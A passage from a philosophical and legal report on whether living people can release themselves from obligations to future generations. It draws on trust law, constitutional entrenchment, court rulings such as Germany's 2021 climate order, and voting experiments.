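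Lechterman does not think this interest rules out lasting gifts. Unlike a colonial government, an old charity does not control a society's basic institutions. Later people can fund causes of their own, and their legislature can override the charity on matters of justice. They still need a reason to follow the donor's instructions, and he finds one only where doing so leaves them better off. Betton's instructions fail this test because they rest on a false belief.

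A third gift is harder to judge. In 1961 Marie Robertson gave Princeton University money to educate people for government service. The university later also used it to train students for other kinds of public service, arguing that the job market had changed. Her family objected. Lechterman assumes for the sake of argument that she believed government should do its own work rather than hire contractors. On that assumption, Princeton was disagreeing with her opinion, not correcting a factual mistake. He thinks such gifts deserve protection because the donor may be right, and because even a donor who is wrong makes later people defend their own opinions.

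To separate false beliefs from disagreements, Lechterman draws on a proposal by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Donors could choose their purposes freely, but officials would review every perpetual trust after a fixed period no longer than a prudent person can foresee. The officials could amend only terms that had become obsolete, and any new purpose would have to be useful and as close as possible to the original. Lechterman would make these reviews automatic, because under the Uniform Trust Code a court reviews a trust's terms only if an interested person asks it to. He suggests officials might review a sample of trusts each year, as tax inspectors do with tax returns.

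Mill's rule leaves a trust in force unless someone finds a reason to change it, whereas Jefferson's laws would lapse automatically. Under Mill's rule, a fund for maintaining a sea wall would continue even if people neglected it for a decade. Officials could redirect the money if the sea had retreated, but not because voters had lost interest in the town the wall protects.

The Princeton dispute also shows why someone other than the obligor should decide which terms are obsolete. The university was bound by the terms and gained flexibility by reading them loosely. An obligor in that position can easily believe that circumstances have changed when it has only changed its mind.

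### Four conditions for consent by proxy

These cases suggest four conditions that a proxy should meet before changing an obligation to someone not yet born:

1. The change benefits each person for whom the proxy acts, and a sensible adult in that person's place would accept it.
2. The proxy does not stand to gain from that person's loss.
3. The final decision rests with someone independent of both the obligor and the other beneficiaries.
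4. The change serves the purpose for which the obligation exists.

No single doctrine imposes all four requirements. Virtual representation can bind an unborn person without a judge, and cy-près often benefits people quite different from those the donor intended. The list is a standard drawn from the cases with the strongest protections, not a rule lawyers already apply.

A proxy who meets these conditions may trade one benefit for another, but cannot give a claim away for nothing, because that would fail the first condition. Living people might therefore justify using up an oil field by leaving something worth more to each of their successors, but not by agreeing among themselves to be released from their obligations.

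### Where the comparison with a generation fails

Because trusts hold property that an accountant can value, the judge in *Swan* could compare the shares in several funds and decide that a missing child would do well enough overall. Nobody can draw up accounts like these for the climate, or for a technology whose effects may last for centuries.

The non-identity problem is a further complication. A tax arrangement rarely determines who is born, so a judge can compare how "a future child of James" would fare under the old and new terms. But the particular people whom a major energy policy brings into existence would not have been born without it, so a judge could not make the same comparison for them.

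It is also unusually easy for everyone in a family to gain from changing a trust, because the gain is often a tax saving. The Chapmans wanted to keep nearly £30,000 that would otherwise have gone to the state. A whole generation has no such outside source of money. Some of its choices, such as research into medicines, may still benefit everyone who comes later, but when it saves money by neglecting a repair, its successors usually pay.

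A trust also has a settlor, who normally writes down its purpose. The Duke's 1971 deed stated his main purpose, and the judge could check the new terms against it. No such document exists for the earth. People who agree that they should preserve the earth for their descendants may disagree about whether that means saving every species or leaving enough wealth to live well without those species. The fourth condition is easier to apply to laws, charters and promises that state their purpose.

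The most serious difference is that a judge in a trust case normally has no share in the fund, whereas any judge deciding what the present generation owes belongs to that generation and pays its taxes. Jefferson made this point when he wrote that two generations have no umpire between them. Public commissioners for future generations may reduce the problem, but they too belong to the present generation, which appoints them.

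One might argue that the living must sometimes act without an independent arbiter, because refusing to decide is also a decision. The emergency power that survived *Chapman* is a precedent for this in trust law. In a 1901 case, Lord Justice Romer imagined a will that ordered trustees to sell a property on a certain date, when a sale would be ruinous. A court could let them wait, even though some beneficiaries were unborn and could not consent. This precedent supports a government that has to put existing nuclear waste somewhere, but it gives much less support to one that only wants to spend less on storage, because the power was meant to save the property for its beneficiaries.

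Living legislators gave the courts their authority to consent for the unborn, but the UK Parliament required that the unborn person benefit and excluded property settled by Act of Parliament. A family that wants to alter such a trust cannot use the 1958 Act and would normally have to ask Parliament to change the law.

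## Whether a constitution can stop the living from repealing protections for the future

A parliament that can change the terms of a trust can usually also repeal the laws that protect future people. A constitution can make such a repeal difficult or forbid it. Suppose a country's constitution bans nuclear power to protect future people from the waste. A government that wants cheap electricity in 2030 cannot drop the ban by an ordinary vote. The same restriction would bind voters in 2130, who may have reactors that produce almost no waste and may badly need the power.

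For this reason the philosopher Axel Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, calls constitutions "double-edged swords". The more firmly a constitution guarantees something to future people, the less freedom it leaves them to adopt their own rules by simple majority. Jefferson and Paine worried about this loss of freedom, while environmentalists since the 1970s have mostly thought about the guarantee.

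How serious that loss is depends on whom the ban protects. If it stops a woman living in 2130 from accepting a risk only to herself, it takes away a choice that should be hers. But she has no authority to waive her duty to people living in 2300, so a ban on burying waste that will leak then only holds her to that duty.

### How hard a rule can be to repeal

The constitutional scholar Richard Albert distinguishes five degrees of entrenchment.

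| Degree | What repeal requires | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | An ordinary majority | Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 |
| Entrenched law | A special majority of the legislature, or a similar hurdle | New Zealand's voting age (75 per cent of MPs, or a referendum) |
| Ordinary constitutional clause | The standard amendment procedure | South Africa's right to a healthy environment (two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of nine provinces) |
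| Specially protected clause | A stricter procedure than the standard one | South Africa's founding values (three-quarters of the National Assembly and six provinces) |
| Unamendable clause | No lawful procedure exists | Germany's guarantee of human dignity |

Even a constitutional clause can change quickly if enough parties agree. Since 2009 Germany's constitution had limited government borrowing, partly to spare later taxpayers. In March 2025 two-thirds majorities in the Bundestag and the Bundesrat exempted much defence spending from the limit and allowed up to €500 billion of extra borrowing for infrastructure and climate protection. The outgoing Bundestag voted after a general election, because the parties in favour would not have had a two-thirds majority in the new Bundestag. By Madison's test, the change was fair to later taxpayers if they get enough in return for the debt.

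Albert rejects unamendable clauses because even a unanimous people could not lawfully change them. He would let a constitution bar any change to a new clause for about a generation. After that, citizens could repeal it by winning two votes, perhaps five years apart. The gap would expose a majority that wanted to drop a nuclear ban only because of high energy prices one winter. But the living would still cast both votes, and a wish to escape an obligation can easily last five years.

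Constitutions more often use unamendable clauses to preserve a system of government than to protect rights. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found such clauses in 28 per cent of 735 past and present constitutions (reported in Tremmel, 2019, *Whose constitution?*). More than a hundred constitutions use them to protect a republic, and a few use them to protect a monarchy. Iran's constitution, adopted in 1979, makes the Islamic character of the state unalterable, although most Iranians alive today were born later.

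Clauses that protect future people are common but mostly recent. According to a count Tremmel cites, the constitutions of 120 countries refer to the environment or sustainable development. Thirty-seven mention future generations, and seven give them a right to the environment. In 2016 the philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy knew of no such clause that could not be amended. Tremmel uses the recent dates to argue against the view that older constitutions are wiser, since almost none of these protections would exist if every country had frozen its constitution in 1900.

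In *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, Gosseries (2014) distinguishes rigidity within a generation from rigidity between generations. A rule that voters adopt in 2026 restrains them for the rest of their lives and also restrains people born later. Tremmel compares rigidity within a generation to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Tremmel objects to a generation binding its successors, but not to it binding itself.

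The comparison with Ulysses only partly fits protections for future people, because Ulysses was protecting himself. A generation that entrenches a limit on pumping groundwater is more like a guardian who puts a child's savings in an account that needs two signatures, so that he cannot spend the money on himself if tempted. He would have no right to the money even if the account needed only one signature.

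Tremmel also asks whether hard-to-change clauses help or harm the people living under them. He thinks the case for flexibility is clearest when a clause harms those people and they want to change it. But a groundwater limit could make people in 2060 poorer and still save people in 2160 from drought. The people of 2060 could reasonably think the limit was bad for them, but that alone would not entitle them to repeal it.

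How much a generation loses through entrenchment depends on what generational sovereignty means, the interest that Lechterman weighed against old gifts. In *Generational Sovereignty*, Gosseries (2016) distinguishes several notions, including jurisdictional sovereignty, which a generation has to the extent that no other generation can enforce rules on it. He argues that institutions for protecting future people can restrict jurisdictional sovereignty a little while making effective political sovereignty fairer between generations. A generation that inherited no old laws and no usable groundwater would be legally free, but it would have fewer real choices than one that inherited both the water and a legal limit on its use.

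### Whether a people outlives its members

Suppose the voters of 2060 want to repeal a groundwater limit that their grandparents put in the constitution. Should they give any weight to their grandparents' decision?

The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara thinks a constitution should stop the living from repealing protections for the future. In his 2023 book *Sovereignty Across Generations*, he argues that a constitution's author is a people that continues through time, and that those alive at any moment are only part of that people. He calls this the sequential view. On the rival serial view, each generation takes over the constitution with no obligation to use it as the previous generation did. Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, defends the serial view.

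Ferrara imagines six generations in a row that each remake the basic structure of the state, for example by replacing a president with a parliamentary government. On the serial view, no generation acts illegitimately. Ferrara thinks this undermines the idea of a constitution, since "higher law becomes indistinguishable from ordinary law". Gosseries agrees that such upheaval could be bad, but he attributes this to harms such as uncertainty for investors. He adds that written constitutions last less than twenty years on average, yet still take precedence over ordinary laws that outlive them.

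Gosseries concludes that "the words of the living should democratically prevail over the words of the dead", and two ideas support his position. First, a person's latest decision replaces her earlier ones. If a patient of sound mind rewrites her instructions for her own medical care, her doctors should follow the new version. Second, the all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Gosseries assumes that present decisions cannot significantly affect the dead, so the dead should have no power over those decisions.

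On Ferrara's view, the voters of 2060 are only part of the people whose constitution they want to change. If that people also includes those who will live in 2160, the voters cannot release themselves from the limit as if they were the whole people. But his argument gives weight to inherited commitments in general, including bad ones. If the grandparents had instead guaranteed farmers unlimited water, the voters of 2060 would have the same reason to be slow to change that guarantee.

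On Gosseries's view, the voters owe their grandparents no obedience and do not wrong the dead by repealing the limit. They may have good reason to follow the amendment procedure, because ignoring it could cause instability. Gosseries accepts that they may still have duties of justice to people born later, and that these can include leaving certain institutions and fundamental rights in place. He also allows that there may be a case for some constitutional rigidity. He denies only that democratic legitimacy requires later people to treat an inherited rule as binding.

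A repeal can therefore be legitimate and still be unjust to the people of 2160. Gosseries's two ideas also limit the authority of the voters of 2060. The all-affected principle denies the dead a say because the decision no longer affects them, but it will greatly affect the people of 2160. And the voters have the last word only until the next generation decides. If they pump so much water that the aquifer collapses, they in effect keep the last word permanently, because nobody can reverse their decision.

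### Whether the dead can rule the living

Ferrara and Gosseries disagree about whether the living should feel bound by the past. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman doubts that one people can exercise legal power over a later one. He argues that only future people can enforce the laws of their time, and that the laws they live under are the ones they themselves affirm. If they leave an old law in place, he presumes they do not want to change it.

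Magaña and González-Ricoy (2025) argue that the dead can subject later people to their laws with the help of living officials. This happens when three conditions hold:

- the earlier generation meant its laws to guide later people,
- later officials treat those laws as reasons for action, and
- the officials have the power to enforce them.

They compare these officials to a line manager who, on instructions from head office, forbids her staff to use the toilet outside set breaks. Head office would be powerless if every line manager refused to pass on such orders. As long as managers comply, the staff are subject to head office as well as to their own manager. Similarly, a judge who applies a constitution from 1787 acts as an intermediary for the people who wrote it.

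A past generation can influence the living without ruling them. Christopher Latham Sholes introduced the QWERTY keyboard in the 1870s, and people still type on it because switching would be expensive. But he didn't order anyone to use it, so typists are not subject to his will.

Beckman could reply that officials can stop upholding the old constitution whenever they like. Magaña and González-Ricoy accept that if all officials abandoned it together, the dead would lose their power. But one judge who ignores it will face other officials who still enforce it, and organising a replacement is difficult. People may therefore live under an old law that most of them would not choose. The dead have the most power where a constitution is rigid and precise and judges follow its framers' intentions, and the least where judges adapt a flexible text to new conditions.

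The disagreement affects how much entrenchment can achieve. If Beckman is right, a nuclear ban adopted today neither takes freedom from the people of 2130 nor protects the people of 2300 from them. If Magaña and González-Ricoy are right, it does both to some degree. Their account explains how one generation can rule a later one, but does not claim that this is wrong. It also implies that a protection written today will depend on judges not yet born, who can weaken it through interpretation even if no one repeals it.

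### Expiry dates and regular reviews

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it, as Jefferson wanted for every law and constitution. González-Ricoy argues that such clauses are a poor way to protect future people. Policies such as replacing a country's power stations take decades, and citizens are less willing to pay for them if they expect a later government to abandon them. A fixed expiry date also restricts the people it is meant to free, since they have to fight to keep a constitution they may be happy with.

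Whether a protection lapses or continues by default matters most when the damage is irreversible. Suppose a groundwater limit expires in 2056 and parliament argues for three years about renewing it. In the meantime, farmers drill new wells and the aquifer collapses. If the limit had stayed in force during the argument, the farmers would have lost three years of extra water, but parliament could still have given them more afterwards.

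A regular review keeps the old rule in force while people reconsider it. Fourteen American states ask their voters at fixed intervals, usually every ten or twenty years, whether to call a constitutional convention. According to figures from 1970 that Tremmel cites, states had held 72 such votes, and voters had said yes in 29. But only 21 conventions followed, because the sitting government or legislature resisted the other eight.

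Tremmel proposes an automatic review every twenty-five years. A commission would sit for about a year and suggest changes to individual clauses. In countries that amend their constitutions by referendum, citizens would then vote on them. If they rejected the changes, the existing constitution would continue. He expects this to make constitutions last longer, citing a study of 935 constitutions in which the more flexible ones tended to survive longer. González-Ricoy also accepts periodic conventions, provided that no part of the constitution lapses and that any change requires wide participation, careful deliberation and broad agreement.

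These proposals address the complaint that later people never get to choose their own constitution. They do less for the generations after that, because each commission also lets the living propose releasing themselves from their obligations. One remedy would be to limit each commission to the powers Mill wanted for officials reviewing old trusts. It could then replace a groundwater limit with a better way of saving the aquifer, but could not abandon the goal of saving it.

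González-Ricoy also considers the argument that rigid constitutions should not be too easy for ordinary politicians to undo, because people adopt them after unusually careful and inclusive debate. He finds this only partly convincing, because later citizens took no part in the debate. The argument is stronger against politicians of the same generation, who had a chance to take part.

### Ordinary legislatures and their contracts

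Most protections for future people are ordinary laws, and one legislature generally cannot stop the next from repealing them. New Zealand's Electoral Act requires 75 per cent of MPs or a referendum to change the voting age, but a simple majority could repeal that requirement.

A legislature can bind its successors more firmly by making a contract. In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres, much of it home to Native American nations, to four companies for $500,000. Nearly every member who voted for the sale had been promised a share in it. Angry voters replaced them, and the new legislature cancelled the sale in 1796. By then the companies had begun reselling the land. One later buyer, Robert Fletcher, sued the man who had sold him 15,000 acres, claiming he lacked good title.

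In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the United States Supreme Court upheld the title. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature may repeal another's general laws. But he treated the sale as a contract, and the American constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts. Later legislatures therefore could not undo the sale, even though a corrupt legislature had made it.

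A contract can lock in harm as well as protection. If a government sells an old forest to a timber company, its successors may have to buy the forest back to save it. If it instead promises a conservation charity never to fell the forest, the charity can hold later governments to the promise, but can also release them from it, perhaps for money.

The Supreme Court later limited what a legislature can promise. In 1867 Mississippi gave a company a charter to run a lottery for twenty-five years, in return for $5,000 and yearly payments. Within three years the state had adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries and passed a law to enforce the ban. The company argued that this broke its contract, but the court rejected the argument in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). Chief Justice Morrison Waite wrote that "no legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals", and that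 the people themselves could not do so.

Waite's principle stops the living from giving away their successors' power to protect the public. For example, a state could not use a contract to promise a chemical firm that no later legislature would regulate its poisons. But the principle does not require anyone to use that power, so a later legislature could still decline to regulate the firm.

In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children asked the Supreme Court of the Philippines to have the government cancel its timber licences because logging was destroying the country's forests. The court allowed them to sue on behalf of their own generation and generations yet unborn. It also held that a timber licence is a privilege that the state may withdraw in the public interest, not a contract protected by the constitution. The ruling let the case go ahead but did not cancel any licences.

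### The German climate order of 2021

In an order of 24 March 2021, usually called *Neubauer*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court protected future freedom without giving the unborn any rights. The order decided four complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The complainants were mostly children and young adults in Germany, along with people in Bangladesh and Nepal and two environmental associations.

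The Act required Germany to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 55 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, and set yearly limits for sectors such as transport and energy. For the years after 2030, it required only that the government set further limits in 2025. The court found the provisions on the 2030 target (section 3(1), second sentence) and the yearly limits (section 4(1), third sentence, with an annex) incompatible with fundamental rights, but only to the extent that the Act lacked adequate rules for cutting emissions from 2031 onwards.

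The judges reasoned from the total carbon dioxide that Germany could still emit. An official advisory council had estimated Germany's share at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020, for a two-in-three chance of keeping global warming to 1.75°C. The emissions the Act allowed up to 2030 would use most of that. Because almost everything people do still causes some emissions, directly or indirectly, cutting them steeply after 2030 could restrict nearly every kind of freedom, from travel to housing.

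The court therefore held that the Act already affected the complainants' freedom, although the restrictions would come later. If the legislature allowed high emissions now, the constitution would later require harsh cuts that the complainants would have to bear. The legislature had to spread the burden more fairly over time and plan early enough for people and businesses to adapt. The court gave it until the end of 2022 to do so.

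The judges did not hold that the 55 per cent target was too low in itself, because the advisory council's estimate was too uncertain to support that finding and the legislature had some discretion. They also found no breach of the state's duty to protect life and health. The people in Bangladesh and Nepal could not rely on the argument about freedom, because Germany's later restrictions would not apply to them.

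The complainants won by asserting their own rights. A girl of fifteen in 2021 would be twenty-five in 2031, when the steep cuts might begin. The court said explicitly that the complainants were not asserting the rights of unborn people or future generations, who do not yet have fundamental rights. Their claims, like those of the children in Gheaus's argument, also protect people born later. But this approach works best for burdens that arrive within a living person's lifetime, because nobody alive could make the same complaint about damage that will begin in 2300.

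Article 20a of the German constitution covers that longer period. It requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, "mindful also of its responsibility towards future generations". The court held that this duty includes climate protection and that judges can enforce it. The court justified the duty on democratic grounds, since politicians work to short election cycles and future people have no voice in present politics. But Article 20a gives no individual a right to sue, and the environmental associations failed when they tried to bring a case as advocates of nature.

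In this report's terms, Article 20a makes the German state an obligor but does not make any future person a claim-holder in law. Those who can challenge a law in court directly for breaching the article are mostly officials, such as a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag. If none of them acts, the duty remains but may go unenforced.

Article 20a could probably also be repealed by two-thirds majorities in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The constitution's unamendable clause protects human dignity and basic principles such as democracy, but does not list Article 20a. Some of the article's protection might survive through human dignity or other rights. Like any repeal, deleting it would not by itself release Germans from a moral duty.

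The legislature responded to the order within months by raising the 2030 target to 65 per cent, adding an 88 per cent target for 2040 and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In 2024 it kept these targets but weakened the separate limits for each sector, so that one sector's extra cuts could make up for another's excess. Whether that was a revision or a partial release from the obligation depends on whether total emissions stay as low as they otherwise would have.

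### The International Court of Justice on later generations

Countries can also take on obligations under international law, which a national parliament cannot repeal. In 2023, at Vanuatu's initiative, the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what states must do about climate change and what the legal consequences are if their failures harm other states or people of present and future generations. The court answered in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025.

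The opinion describes present generations as trustees of humanity who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on, an idea it calls intergenerational equity. States must consider the interests of future generations and the long-term effects of their own conduct when they carry out their climate obligations. But the court treated intergenerational equity as a guide to interpreting existing rules, not as a separate obligation, and it did not create a representative who could make or waive claims for the unborn.

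The court did say that states owe their obligations to protect the climate to the international community as a whole, or to all parties to the relevant treaty. A state that suffers damage can settle its own claim to compensation, but it cannot waive what the polluter owes to the others.

Leaving a treaty does not end all of these obligations either. The Paris Agreement lets a state withdraw on one year's notice, and the United States has done so. The court held that customary international law separately requires every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate. The opinion is not binding, so a government that disagrees can ignore it until another court applies it or another state insists on it.

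## Whether a majority or its representatives can release on behalf of the future

Constitutions and treaties can slow a majority down, but living people amend them, interpret them and decide whether to enforce them. Where no such protection exists, an ordinary vote is enough to end a policy that protects future people. Suppose a country charges a levy on electricity to pay for guarding its nuclear waste after the reactors close. Its parliament then abolishes the levy, and most voters approve. Supporters might say that the country has released itself from the obligation the levy was meant to meet.

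### The case for letting the majority decide

Somebody has to decide how much to spend on guarding the waste, and only living people can. They will disagree about the amount. A majority vote is a fair way to settle it because it gives every voter equal weight and prevents anyone from imposing her own answer just because she feels sure of it.

The alternative is a guardian who can overrule the voters on behalf of future people. *Political Representation of Future Generations* (Zwarthoed, 2018) sets out a common objection to such representatives. Constituents normally choose their representative, tell her what they want and monitor her, but future people can do none of this. If a guardian triples the levy because she thinks people in 2400 would want her to, nobody from 2400 can correct her, and the voters who have to pay cannot dismiss her.

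Zwarthoed replies with a distinction drawn by the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. We control some representatives by threatening to remove them, but we rely on others, such as judges and nannies, mainly because we checked their honesty and competence before appointing them. A careful appointment might produce a trustworthy guardian too, but the living would have to make it. The philosopher Karsten Klint Jensen calls this the Münchhausen problem, after the baron who claimed he pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If the living care too little about future people, we cannot trust them to choose a good guardian, and if they care enough, they do not need one. Zwarthoed answers that people's concern isn't fixed, and that hearing someone argue for future people may increase it.

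Future people will probably outnumber the living by a very large margin. If everyone had one vote, and representatives cast votes on behalf of future people, the living would lose every time, even on how much food and medicine they could keep.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which discusses nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, Shulman and Thornley offer a further argument for deferring to voters. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often argue that the loss would be overwhelming if later generations never existed. A government that acted on this premise would demand extreme sacrifices from the living for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They call such a policy democratically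 unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it, and add that there are clear moral objections to imposing such a policy.

They want governments to rely instead on cost-benefit analysis, which is based largely on what citizens would pay for their own benefit. They argue that this alone would justify spending far more than the United States now does. By their estimate, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade. They value cutting the risk of a global catastrophe by half a percentage point at about $8 trillion, counting only American lives, at $11.8 million each. The measures they recommend would cost $400 billion.

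Some projects, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for the living. For these, Shulman and Thornley would add citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, which is what people would give up to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but should not urge the government to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

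On this view, citizens' willingness to pay limits what a government should charge them. Shulman and Thornley do not claim that it also limits what citizens owe, nor does that follow. Their proposal works best for disasters that threaten the living, such as pandemics, because measures that protect the living also protect their descendants. But nuclear waste that leaks in 500 years threatens no current voter. Shulman and Thornley discount benefits ten years away at 3 per cent a year, and at that rate deaths 500 years away would count for almost nothing. The case for the levy would then depend almost entirely on voters' altruism.

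### Where a majority's power would have to come from

No voter can release her neighbours from what they owe to someone born in 2400. Jefferson's premise that a group has no powers its members lack implies that a million voters could not do so either, but groups sometimes do have such powers. Twelve jurors together can convict a defendant, for example, though none of them could alone. They have that power because a legal system gives it to them and the defendant is subject to that system. A majority that claims power over people in 2400 needs a comparable source for it.

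Majorities usually justify their power over a minority by pointing out that the minority took part on equal terms and may win next time. A voter who wanted to keep the levy could argue for it, vote for it and campaign to bring it back. Someone born in 2400 can do nothing until long after the money is gone. Because she had no vote, she does not belong to the kind of outvoted minority this justification covers.

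The all-affected principle, which holds that people affected by a decision are entitled to a say in it, makes the majority's position harder to defend. The political philosopher Robert Goodin applies it to everyone whose interests a decision will probably affect. The principle helps to explain why denying women the vote was unjust. But if it is right, a vote on the levy excludes most of the people entitled to take part, because the waste will stay dangerous for thousands of years.

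Beckman proposes a narrower reading, on which a decision affects people only if it determines their legal rights and duties. Each generation can change the laws it inherits, so on this reading today's laws do not affect later people. This may be true of the levy, which a parliament in 2100 could bring back. It is not much help with the waste, because a later parliament could not undo a leak by changing the law.

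Taken literally, the all-affected principle would make nearly every government decision illegitimate, because nearly all affect someone not yet born. Zwarthoed mentions the more practical option of leaving the vote with the living but limiting what they can decide, for example by giving representatives of future people a veto.

Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, argue that human rights should limit what a majority may decide for future people. A majority may not vote to let a minority starve, because majorities must make decisions within the limits set by basic rights. Future people will be human and will have the same rights, so their rights should limit majorities too.

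Beyleveld and colleagues take these rights from the work of the American philosopher Alan Gewirth. The rights protect what anyone needs to act at all, or to act with any general chance of success, such as life, health, food and shelter. People in 2400 will need these things whatever they value, just as they will need the habitable planet that Palombella wants to protect. Beyleveld and colleagues distinguish these needs from preferences that depend on circumstances. For example, people who grow up in cities may not care about wilderness. This suggests that a majority has more freedom to build on a scenic valley than to poison a water supply.

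Beyleveld and colleagues also favour a version of the will theory, but unlike the usual version, theirs gives future people rights against the living. If they are correct, a majority that waived the rights of people in 2400 would be taking over the control that those rights are supposed to give those people.

The voters also gain from the release, which would disqualify them as proxies under the conditions drawn from trust law. If the levy costs each household £40 a year, the prospect of saving that money gives even unselfish voters a reason to believe that the waste is safe, whether or not it is.

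### Changing the law and ending the obligation

The arguments for majority rule mainly support a majority's authority to decide what the state will enforce. Suppose parliament abolishes the levy by 320 votes to 280. Tax officials must then stop collecting it, even if they think the vote unjust, because they no longer have the authority to take the money. People who disagree about what they owe to the future still need to know which rules apply to them, and a vote can settle that even if the majority is wrong.

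Ending the moral obligation takes a different authority, one that normally belongs to the people to whom the obligation is owed. The 320 members do not have it, so people who will live near the waste still have a claim that it be kept safe. This gives the next parliament a reason to bring back the levy or pay for the guards another way. If the store leaks in 2400 because nobody guarded it, the victims can say that earlier people wronged them. An electricity company may legally stop paying the levy, but it cannot answer its critics by saying that the voters released it from the moral obligation.

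A claim can exist even if no court will enforce it. In English law, a creditor who waits more than six years usually cannot sue for an ordinary debt, but the debt still exists, and a debtor who pays it cannot demand the money back. Such a claim is worth much less to the creditor than one she can enforce. Similarly, repealing a law that protects the people of 2400 would leave them worse off. That is a good reason to keep the law, but it doesn't show that repeal cancels what they are owed.

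A vote can still affect what people morally ought to do. If a levy and an income tax would pay for the guards equally well, the obligation allows either. Once parliament chooses the income tax, citizens ought to pay it. This is a revision, because the waste is as safe as before. Parliament may also have to decide how safe the waste must be. If experts disagree about whether the yearly risk of a leak should be below one in 100,000 or one in a million, a vote might reasonably settle the standard, though it could not reasonably set the standard at no protection.

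A vote may also make it pointless for one person to act alone. After the levy ends, a householder could still send £40 to the treasury every year, but the store would remain unguarded. She may have no duty to send money that would achieve nothing. But no one has released her, and she may still have a duty to support a campaign or a private fund that could protect the store.

### How voters behaved when they could use up a resource

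A majority might be good at protecting later people even if it lacks the authority to release itself from its obligations to them. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a game in which groups of five people, called generations, played one after another. The first group had a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the players took no more than 50 units in total; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow. An equal share of the safe total was 10 units per player, but a player earned most by taking 20.

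When players decided individually, 68 per cent took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 games that went on to a second group still had a full pool. Two pools remained for the third group and none for the fourth.

In another version, each of the five players voted on how much everybody should take, and each received the median of the votes. All 20 pools survived in every generation.

For example, if every player wants either 10 or 20 units, a single player taking 20 ruins the pool when there is no vote, because the group uses 60 units even if the other four take 10. With a vote, everyone takes 10 as long as at least three players choose it. If 68 per cent of people are willing to take 10, about 15 per cent of randomly formed groups of five will consist entirely of such people, but about 81 per cent will contain at least three.

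Voting also raised the share of people choosing 10 units or fewer to 88 per cent, which would give them a majority in nearly 99 per cent of groups. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people are happy to leave something for later groups as long as others in their own group cannot take advantage of them.

The vote worked well only when it bound everybody. In a third version, three players had to follow a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked, and many more pools ran out. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by repeatedly drawing from the players' decisions. In these simulations, 84 per cent of pools survived fifteen generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound only three.

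Voters were also less likely to preserve the pool when doing so cost them more. Each time the experimenters lowered the safe limit by 10 units, the chance that a group would preserve the pool fell by about 15 percentage points. A real electorate may likewise keep a cheap levy and abandon an expensive one, though the people the expensive levy protects need it just as much.

### A negotiator for later groups

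Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, object that this solution depends on enough voters being altruistic. They tested whether having someone speak for later people would help. Groups of three students at a Japanese university played in sequence, and each group had ten minutes to choose between two payments and decide how to share the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged.

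If every group took the larger sum, the payments would fall from 3,600 yen to 2,700, 1,800, 900 and finally nothing. If every group took the smaller sum, each would get 2,700 yen. Taking the smaller sum, the sustainable choice, cost a group 900 yen, or 300 yen per person.

In some sequences, one of the three members had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. Sixty per cent of groups with a negotiator chose the sustainable option, compared with 28 per cent of groups without one. Given the number of sequences, that is 21 groups out of 35 and 7 out of 25. The other two members also spoke more favourably of the sustainable option when there was a negotiator. The effect was greatest in groups with few members who were already generous.

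The numbers are small, and the 180 students whose choices Kamijo and colleagues analysed had an average age of nineteen. Groups could also see what earlier groups in their sequence had chosen, so their decisions were not fully independent. Still, the result suggests that a representative with no veto can change a decision by taking part in it.

Neither experiment can show whether a majority has the authority to release itself from obligations to future generations. In the first, the rules allowed any group to empty the pool, and nobody had promised the later groups anything. A majority vote to take 20 units would have shown how generous the players were, but not whether the later groups had a claim to the pool. The success of voting is a good reason to let voters manage a resource, just as a trustee's honest record is a good reason to let her manage a fund. But managing something well does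 not entitle voters or a trustee to give it away.

The negotiators in the second experiment were more like proxies. Fourteen of the 35 groups with a negotiator still took the larger payment. Even if the negotiator agreed to this, he could not have released the other two members from anything they owed to later groups. The later groups had not authorised him to give anything up, and his own pay came out of the larger payment.

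Voters may also protect some future people better than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies that used the same kind of game, one with 1,393 people assigned to artificial groups and one with 1,781 people who considered future beneficiaries from Japan or China. In both, people chose the sustainable option more often when it would benefit future members of their own group, and less often when it would benefit outsiders. Voters deciding whether to bury waste that could pollute a neighbouring country's river may be less careful about the neighbour's descendants than about their own.

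### Representatives in Israel, Hungary, Finland and Wales

Several countries have created official representatives for future people. Their powers vary, but the best-known offices exist to warn, advise, investigate or object. None has the authority to release the living from their obligations by accepting a loss on behalf of future people.

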